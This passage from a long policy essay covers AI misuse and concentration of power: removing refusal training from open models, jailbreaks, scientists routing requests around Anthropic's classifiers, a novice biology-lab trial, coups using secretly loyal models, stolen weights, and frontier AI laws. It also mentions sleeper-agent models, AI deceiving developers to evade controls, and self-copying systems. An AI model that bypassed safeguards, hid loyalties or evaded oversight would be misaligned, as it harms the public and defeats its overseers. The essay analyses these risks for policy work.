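An experienced criminal could take over at that point, but a novice usually could not. For now, open models probably help people who already know how to hack more than they increase the number of people capable of a major attack.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

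A developer that publishes a model's weights loses controls such as monitoring, account bans and classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Companies with closed models use these controls constantly. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June, although that number covers every kind of violation, including use from countries the company does not serve.

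The main safeguard left in a published model is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily, and one common method is called abliteration. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. So someone who wants a model without refusals can usually download one already altered.

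Refusals can also weaken by accident. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and Nvidia warn that tuning, merging or compressing a model can damage its protections while leaving its performance intact. They advise organisations that run open models to add their own filters, access limits and human oversight. Criminals who run open models have no reason to follow this advice.

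People also get around the safeguards on closed models. FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But xAI and Google can fix those models for every user at once. The developer of a model with published weights can fix a similar weakness only in the next version, and people can keep using the old one.

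### Safety tests of GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, so testers examined its safeguards closely. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed.

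The testers then gave the model ten practical tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused to continue in up to 300 rounds of work. A user could therefore get help with attacks by not mentioning a crime. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded those answers for willingness and detail but did not check whether they were correct.

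The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, set it in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI's result may differ because of how the requests were worded, since CAISI also saw no refusals when it left out the malicious purpose. AISI's testers found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after they repeated the request a few times.

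CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so its results are only a lower bound on what a determined user could get from the model. They apply mainly to people who would type a request but would not look for an altered copy.

These tests also suggest that an attacker may get more from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one, because the closed one may refuse to write an attack. On CAISI's main test of attack development, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 21, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But CAISI ran the American models with the companies' service-level safeguards switched off, and ordinary customers have to use those models with the safeguards on.

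### What Anthropic found in biology

The September disclosure also included five biological cases from Anthropic, which says that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared such evidence before. In May 2026 one of its classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries the company does not serve access to models. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

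In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning work on bird flu with Claude. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such requests on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. In a third case, a reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers did not block the request because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved toxins that might have become either medicines or weapons.

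All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim any of them meant harm. It withheld their names and countries partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The company also looked at 30 days of use by institutions linked to hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show professionals working hard to get around the safeguards on American models, sometimes for research that could be dangerous, but they don't show a terrorist or a novice building a weapon.

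Anthropic could find these cases, like GTG-1002, because the requests passed through its service. If the same scientists had run GLM-5.2 on a university server, Z.ai would not have known. Misuse of open models tends to be discovered when the attacker makes a mistake or falls for a decoy. The attacker whose agent ran on DeepSeek was discovered because the agent misconfigured a file server, and Symantec caught its attacker with a decoy. The number of known cases therefore doesn't show whether people misuse closed models more than open ones.

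Providers of closed services also can't see everything their users do. Part of the chikungunya platform's traffic came under an arrangement in which the provider keeps no records of what users ask. Anthropic also could not follow requests once the platform had sent them to another company's model.

### Novices in a laboratory

A biological attack takes far more than instructions. The attacker has to obtain materials without attracting attention, work with them safely in an equipped laboratory, and produce and release something that is still dangerous. Much laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn more by watching and practising than by reading.

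Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Participants received no training in techniques beyond laboratory safety and had to work out for themselves which supplies they needed.

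The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the group with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

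On most other measures, the group with models did slightly better. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through the intermediate steps of almost every task. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have helped somewhat or even done slight harm, but they probably did not triple the chance of success.

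For the three core tasks together, the pooled estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). Applied to the internet group's success rate, it implies that about 7 in 100 novices would finish without a model and about 9 with one (interval 5 to 16). These novices were given a working laboratory, which is the rare ingredient *m* in the formula above.

The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had also expected far more successes in both groups, and a much bigger benefit from AI, than the trial found.

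The transcripts suggest why strong test scores did not turn into laboratory results. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and supplies wrong, and a novice could not tell. People who used the models more did no better. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows how to do the physical steps.

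It is hard to judge how far these results apply to a real attacker. A real attacker would find the work harder, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately without having to combine them into one project. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and most of the trial used models that now look old, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Anthropic says its tests clearly placed Opus 4 and other 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Given the usual lag of two to eight months, the best open models have probably passed the trial's models too.

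### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, treats these two dangers separately. Its CB-1 threshold concerns chemical and biological weapons that somebody has already developed. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold.

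CB-2, which concerns new weapons, used to describe a model that could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the revised version requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face the new wording requires greater capability, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace its best scientist.

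The two thresholds concern different people. Many people have an undergraduate science degree, so help with known weapons could spread the danger widely. Developing a new weapon still requires a capable team with a laboratory, so a model that helps with this mostly makes a few groups more dangerous. Some of those groups work for governments and are covered in "Misuse by those who control the strongest models".

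The safeguards also differ, because designers can build a classifier to recognise requests about known weapons but cannot list substances that do not exist yet. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through. The company says the classifier worked as intended, since it was meant to keep known weapons away from novices. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it had checked.

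Some types of misuse have spread much further than others. Small groups already commit serious cybercrime with AI. At least one closed model has probably been able to give significant help with known biological weapons since April 2026, though behind safeguards, and open models could be close. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks. But as the laboratory trial showed, a model that scores well on such tasks may be of little help to a novice doing lab work. There is no public evidence that anyone outside expert teams can use AI to develop a novel weapon.

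### The marginal risk of a new release

Releasing an open model may add little risk even if the model is much more useful for misuse than a search engine, because people may already have an equally helpful model.

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary precaution with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

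When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers already had GLM-5.2, which helped develop attacks without refusing. The release therefore gave them only the capabilities that GLM-5.2 lacked. The finding that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each is relevant, but measuring the marginal risk also requires testing GLM-5.2 on the same fixes.

Stronger closed models were also available in August, but they are harder to count because their safeguards stop only some attackers. Some get caught, while others use stolen keys or jailbreaks. Leaving these models out of the comparison would be fair only if the safeguards always worked. If attackers could use them freely, GLM-5.3 would add almost nothing. A comparison that looks only at capability rests on that assumption, so it underestimates what publication adds.

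OpenAI used marginal risk to decide whether to publish its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this baseline shifts with each new model, so the next one appears to add less risk. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

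Model releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. If ten developers publish models one after another, and each model raises the risk by 10 per cent over the one before, the final risk is about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10). Yet every developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. Measuring each release against a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would reveal the total increase. But it would also blame the tenth developer for risk that mostly existed already, and stopping that developer alone would prevent only the last 10 per cent increase.

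A regulator needs both measurements. The fixed baseline shows how dangerous the world has become and how much defenders must prepare for. The moving baseline shows how much stopping a particular release would help.

### Whether open models help defenders more than attackers

The marginal risk of a release could be negative if defenders gained more from it than attackers did. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry's public letter of 24 July supporting open weights, includes this argument. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

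The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But it argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks, and that flaws are found sooner when many teams can look for them. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The break-in at Hugging Face gave the signatories a good example. When the company investigated, it tried to analyze the attackers' code with Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders.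 He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, opposes restrictions on broader grounds. It argues that the greater danger at present is the government favouring one kind of model over another, which would threaten innovation and liberty. It also cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of the flexibility of open models helping, although it wrongly attributes the attack to Claude instead of OpenAI's agents. Its commentary barely covers biological weapons, where the argument that open models help defenders is weakest.

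Amodei made that point on 27 July in a post for Anthropic replying to the letter. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He compares the defence with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. A defender with the same model as the attacker would still have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people.

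Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic competes with those models. But their arguments conflict less than they seem to, because most of the letter's security examples concern software and Amodei's main example is biological. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines within days, so defenders can benefit from a good model almost as fast as attackers do, at least where people install the update. In biology, the attacker's advantage would last much longer. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that novices are close to using that advantage, but it tested older, less capable models than the ones Amodei is talking about.

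Amodei would require tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, rather than ban open models. He points out that forbidding American businesses to use open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Defenders also do not always need published weights, because a closed developer can give vetted organisations a version with fewer restrictions (see "Policies for capabilities that are already widely available"). Hugging Face might not have needed an open model if Anthropic could have quickly confirmed that the people examining the attack were its victims.

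## Misuse by those who control the strongest models

Amodei described two "nightmare scenarios" in his July post for Anthropic, and an attack by a small group is the second. His primary concern is the first, in which an authoritarian government builds models more powerful than America's and uses them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers it "irrelevant" to this danger whether anyone publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army, for drones, and to the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance.

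If the first scenario requires the best systems in existence, it could be carried out only by people who own those systems, work on them, steal them or govern the country where they are located, not by someone with a downloaded model from last year. Premise 3, that catastrophic misuse requires only a fixed level of capability, would then be false for some of the worst misuse.

### Governments with superior AI

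In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei imagines a nation with 100 million AI "geniuses". It could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacturing, weapons research and intelligence. He compares a country three years behind that nation in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

How powerful a country's AI must be for military dominance depends on what its rivals have, because the same 100 million geniuses would give it no such advantage over a rival that also had them. Amodei made a similar point in January. He thought drones could stop drones, and better cyberdefence could stop cyberattacks, only if the defender had comparably powerful AI. He was also unsure that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, since a superior AI might locate missile submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches.

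The three-year gap in Amodei's comparison is much longer than the lags evaluators have measured. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are two to eight months behind, and Amodei himself thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.

A short lag could still become decisive if growth speeds up, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains. When a country's strength grows at a constant percentage rate, a rival six months behind always has the same fraction of that strength. When the growth rate itself keeps rising, the fraction shrinks, even if both countries follow the same curve. For example, suppose that strength is proportional to 1/*d*, where *d* is the time left until the curve would reach infinity. A follower with a lag of *k* has *d* + *k* left, so the leader is stronger by a factor of

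1 + *k*/*d*

With a lag of six months, the leader is 10 per cent stronger when *d* is five years, 50 per cent stronger when it is one year, and seven times as strong when it is one month. No real economy or army could follow such a curve to its end, but a leader might not need it to, because it could make a temporary advantage permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has exploited yet. Cyberattacks would be especially useful against an automated army, because the attacker could take control of the weapons as well as disable them.

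Repression doesn't require the strongest models, and governments already use AI for it. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes face-recognition networks that cover whole cities, software that removes social-media posts in real time, and "pre-crime" dashboards that try to predict offences. More capable AI would add to these systems. According to The Decoder, the four tools that worry Amodei most are swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to one person over years, and strategic advice. Such tools could make autocrats less dependent on people, who sometimes refuse to carry out orders.

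A government that wants to repress its citizens has to be stronger than they are, but it doesn't have to be ahead of other governments. Amodei accepts that several equally matched powers could each still oppress their own populations. Because most citizens have no powerful AI of their own, the AI capability needed for repression changes little as the best models improve, and a trailing government could reach it with a downloaded model. Few people command a police force, however, so this risk is concentrated more by political office than by access to the best model.

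One objection to Amodei's emphasis on authoritarian states is that a government can be cruel at home without threatening anyone abroad, so military judgments should depend on whether it is aggressive. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sells its models to American government and defence customers. The firm concludes that Anthropic objects to capability in the wrong state's hands. It says this may be right as American policy "but it is not a safety argument". This is a fair criticism of the July post, which hardly mentions what an American government might do with superior AI. In the June essay, however, Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

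### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a few people could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They argue that anyone who seizes power today needs many soldiers to fight, officials to obey and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom can refuse or raise the alarm. AI could remove this protection in three ways.

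The first is AI that is openly loyal to one person. If autonomous weapons replace soldiers and AI systems replace officials, a head of state could insist that these systems put his commands first. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about this, but think competition with other armies could rush them. A plotter would not have to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

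The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could order its internal models to make the next generation loyal to him while it appears to serve the public. Each generation would then build the same loyalty into its successor, until the army buys a system that is secretly loyal to him. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Those experiments show that a model can have a hidden aim, but not that the aim would survive several generations of training and a military's tests.

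Third, a few executives or officials could keep exclusive access to the best models and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into military robots. Using copies of an obedient model instead of a thousand human engineers to build a secret weapon would also remove the chance that one of the engineers becomes a whistleblower.

Exclusive access works only if the plotters' models are much better than everyone else's, so the capability it requires rises as other models improve. Secret loyalty also depends on a lead, because the plotters' models have to hide their loyalty from the inspectors' tools. With open loyalty, a president who commands machines that can replace soldiers needs no technical lead.

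A company could also gain power without planning to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an unintentional seizure, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. By then, the company could have intelligence analysis and cyberweapons that rival a state's, without the democratic checks. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranks AI companies like his own as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they own the data centres, know best how to use the models and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He compares them to the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state.

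In both coups and misalignment, many capable systems work together against people who rely on them. The main difference is whether a person chose the goal. The leading developers' internal models are the most likely source of both, for the same reasons. Several of the defences that Davidson and colleagues recommend against coups would also help against misaligned systems, such as audits for hidden aims, monitoring and better security. But a company that fears misalignment wants its monitoring to work, while a chief executive who plans a coup may be able to switch it off. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards.

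### Objections to the coup argument

The argument depends on systems that do not clearly exist yet. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A company also starts without an army, so it would have to build one unnoticed, hack into the state's military systems or sell the state a compromised system, and each could fail.

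A more uncomfortable objection is that preventing coups may not be worthwhile, even if they are possible. Suppose that rule by a small group would be a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI systems, and that a successful coup would rule out such a takeover by ending the race to build stronger AI. If the harm of an AI takeover is set at 1 and its chance without a coup is 20 per cent, the expected harm is 0.2 without the coup and 0.1 with it. Under these assumptions, the coup would do less expected harm whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10 per cent.

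One reply is that the plotters would make an AI takeover easier. Most people would oppose their plan, so the plotters could not have many people monitor their AI systems and would have to trust the systems. If the systems then handed over power as instructed, alignment had probably gone well, and the chance of an AI takeover had been below 20 per cent all along. The critics answer that a misaligned system might keep the new ruler in place as a useful front and remove him later. The figure of a tenth is also a guess. One of the report's authors has argued that rule by one person might be worse than an AI takeover, in which case a coup would never be the better outcome.

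Other critics worry that a political leader who takes the threat seriously might put his own allies in charge of the AI laboratories, which would make a coup easier for his side. Developers could instead train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developers. That would protect against a corrupt chief executive, but it can also make misalignment more dangerous, because a model that resists its own developer is harder to correct if its values turn out to be wrong.

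### Stolen weights

Only a few people run a laboratory, and a board or a government can vet them, but far more people might be able to break into it. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, insiders or outsiders who copied a system out of a company could also use it to seize power.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets more than a follower gets through distillation, because the weights are the model itself. On the day of the theft, the thief has no lag behind that model, which may be one the developer has never released, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Most of the company's safeguards are part of its service, so they don't come with the weights.

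A stolen model doesn't improve, so a thief who cannot train a successor will be about a year behind the strongest models after a year. If the threshold for danger rises over time, the theft may matter only during the first months. If the threshold is fixed, the thief remains dangerous for as long as it keeps the model. A state with its own researchers and chips could do better by using the stolen model to help build the next one.

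If a state steals the weights and keeps them secret, only one more actor reaches the frontier. Evaluators can't test its copy, so published estimates of the lag would not change. If a criminal posted the weights online, the effect would be much like an open release. An intruder might also alter the training code, without stealing anything, so that the company's next model was secretly loyal to an outsider.

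It is hard to know how much of this has happened. Amodei's post for Anthropic quotes US Vice President J. D. Vance's 2025 warning that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" for military, intelligence and surveillance purposes. In the quoted passage, Vance does not identify a theft of a frontier model's weights. Amodei wants the law to require strong security for weights. This proposal belongs with those in "Policies for capabilities that are already widely available".

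### The contrast redrawn

The type of threshold better predicts who can cause a catastrophe than the division between misuse and misalignment does. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Fixed threshold | Moving threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | A small group makes a known biological weapon with a published model | A company's leaders seize power with models far better than anyone else's |
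| **Misalignment** | A system that copies itself from server to server arranges the release of a pathogen | A system escapes its developer and takes over by outwitting the defenders' best models |

Misuse can be more concentrated than misalignment. Only a few people could carry out the company's coup, but any careless operator of a capable enough open model might one day start the self-copying system. The usual contrast, in which misuse is widespread and misalignment is concentrated, compares the small group's biological weapon with the system that outwits its defenders.

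Which column a real case belongs in can depend on its details. A coup that relies on robot soldiers has a nearly fixed threshold, as does domestic repression, although both also require political power that few people have. Someone with a stolen model can reach a moving threshold without being a leading developer. But the table still shows why a coup follows the pattern that people expect of misalignment, because last year's model is little use to plotters if everyone who might resist them has a newer one.

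### The danger of keeping power among few

Measures that keep strong models away from small groups leave them with a few companies and governments, which become more powerful in relation to everyone else. A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose that *n* organisations have equally strong models. Each has a chance *q* per year of trying to seize power, and each of the others independently has a chance *b* of stopping it. Each also has a chance *p* per year of letting a small group use its model for a catastrophic attack. While these chances are small, the total risk per year is roughly

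*nq*(1 − *b*)^(*n* − 1) + *np*

With invented values of 1 per cent for *q*, 50 per cent for *b* and 0.1 per cent for *p*, a single organisation creates a risk of 1.1 per cent per year, nearly all of it from a seizure of power. Six organisations create a risk of about 0.8 per cent, because they restrain one another. Twenty create a risk of 2 per cent, almost all from small groups. Six gives the lowest risk with these values, but the result depends heavily on *b*. If the other organisations are too weak to stop a seizure, adding more of them gives no protection.

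Many supporters of open weights fear that too few organisations will have strong models. Fortune (2026) reports that one critic accuses Anthropic of wanting only itself and the American government to decide who gets very powerful AI. His evidence is weak because it is a remark that unnamed people attribute to Amodei. The investor David Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily meet. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Amodei himself dislikes how power in the industry has become concentrated "overnight" and by accident. He could be sincere about this and still favour rules that help his company, so the structure of the rules matters more than his motives.

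Open weights limit some kinds of power. A customer who can run a model independently is harder to overcharge or cut off, and Amodei agrees with the industry's letter that open models strengthen competition for at least some uses. Outsiders can also examine a published model for hidden loyalties, which they cannot do with one a company keeps private.

But publishing a model's weights does not give people the chips needed to run it. Amodei expects the hardware that trains a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it later. If a leading company runs a million copies and a university runs ten copies of an equally good model, the company has 100,000 times as much labour. The company can also use everything that others publish while keeping its own best model private. People who download weights may therefore raise the risk of small attacks without being able to stop a seizure of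 power.

The main exceptions are organisations that have many chips but no frontier model, such as cloud companies and some governments. Published weights could make these organisations strong enough to resist a leading developer. Published weights could also give a repressive government with large data centres a capable model that no foreign company can switch off.

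## What rules for frontier developers alone reach and miss

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have responded to the risk of an AI catastrophe by putting duties on the few companies that train the largest models. The European Union has comparable rules inside its much broader AI Act. If catastrophic risk comes mostly from those companies, this approach is efficient because it leaves thousands of smaller firms alone. But many of the people who could misuse a model, or lose control of one, don't work for a company that these laws cover.

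### The case for regulating the largest developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for this approach. Under entity-based regulation, governments would mainly regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than particular models or the ways people use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to the rules for banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, while a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They think an AI service is more like the bank's product, because it needs constant monitoring as attackers find new ways to abuse it.

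They argue that misalignment arises during training and that users can do little about it afterwards. A hospital that pays for access to a model receives a finished product and usually cannot detect whether it tends to deceive. Users may also be the victims, and a law regulating how people use models would help little against a model that blackmails or defrauds its user.

This is convincing for closed models but less so for open ones, because a company that tunes published weights is more than a user. If it tunes them on poor data, it can make the model misaligned by accident, as the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest.

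Rules about the properties of models would not address dangers that come from a company's conduct. A developer might guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign state steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a company with two models. One is a highly capable agent that lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if each looked acceptable when tested separately.

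Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. They estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers. Small companies would be exempt, and the government could concentrate its few experts where they matter most. They expect a trigger based on spending to need less updating than one based on models, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the technology.

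If dangerous behaviour triggered regulation, a company could avoid being regulated by not looking for that behaviour. Researchers also disagree about which tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a chief purpose of regulation, for now, is to answer these questions. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of workshops on frontier regulation, came to a similar view. They considered it too early to require specific safety measures and suggested starting with a registry, through which developers would give the government details of their largest models.

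If the biggest spenders encounter new dangers first, as Pilz and colleagues argue, overseeing them covers misuse as well as misalignment until others catch up, because until then they can control who uses the dangerous capability. How much that time helps depends on how quickly a warning reaches other people. If a developer reports to the government every three months, a danger it discovers just after one report could wait three months for the next. If others took four months to catch up, that would leave one month to prepare before an open-weight model could do the same thing.

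### Who the laws cover

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or intends to. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definitions.

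Combining a test for models with a test for companies leaves two gaps. A large developer's small model is not a frontier model, even if better training methods have made it more capable than last year's largest model. A company that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet is a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish basic facts about any model it released and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety plan or face the civil penalties in California and New York, which apply only to large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover such a company from the start.

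New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and had a minimum training cost of $100 million, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. An amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. The final law also lacks the independent audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Dropping distilled models matters most for misuse, since distillation is one way that dangerous capabilities spread.

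The European Union's threshold is lower and more flexible. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers can rebut the presumption by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, as Bullock and colleagues (2024) explain in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. To decide, it considers factors such as test results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold, while in California a state department reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

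Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Maldonado notes that the code of practice accompanying the Act concentrates on four kinds of risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

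### What developers have to do

The three American laws mostly require a large developer to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. They do not set a level of safety that the plan must achieve. They also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Illinois's governor signed the newest law in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* compares it with the other two. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and checks.

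| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
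| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For misalignment, the most important duties concern internal use. The safety plan must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments. These duties apply before release, so they can cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which customers have never used. But the state learns only what the developer's assessments have found.

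The plan must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. But the developer must report a theft only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state copied a model and used it for espionage, the developer could know about the theft and still have no duty under these laws to report it.

Developers must also report loss of control that causes death or injury, and any harm that results from what the laws call a catastrophic risk. Even if nobody gets hurt, they must report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it is exempt.

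It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would have qualified. Nobody died, so the answer would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether their behaviour showed that a catastrophe had become more likely. The reporting deadlines start only once the developer knows enough, so the days before OpenAI discovered its agents' role would not have counted toward them.

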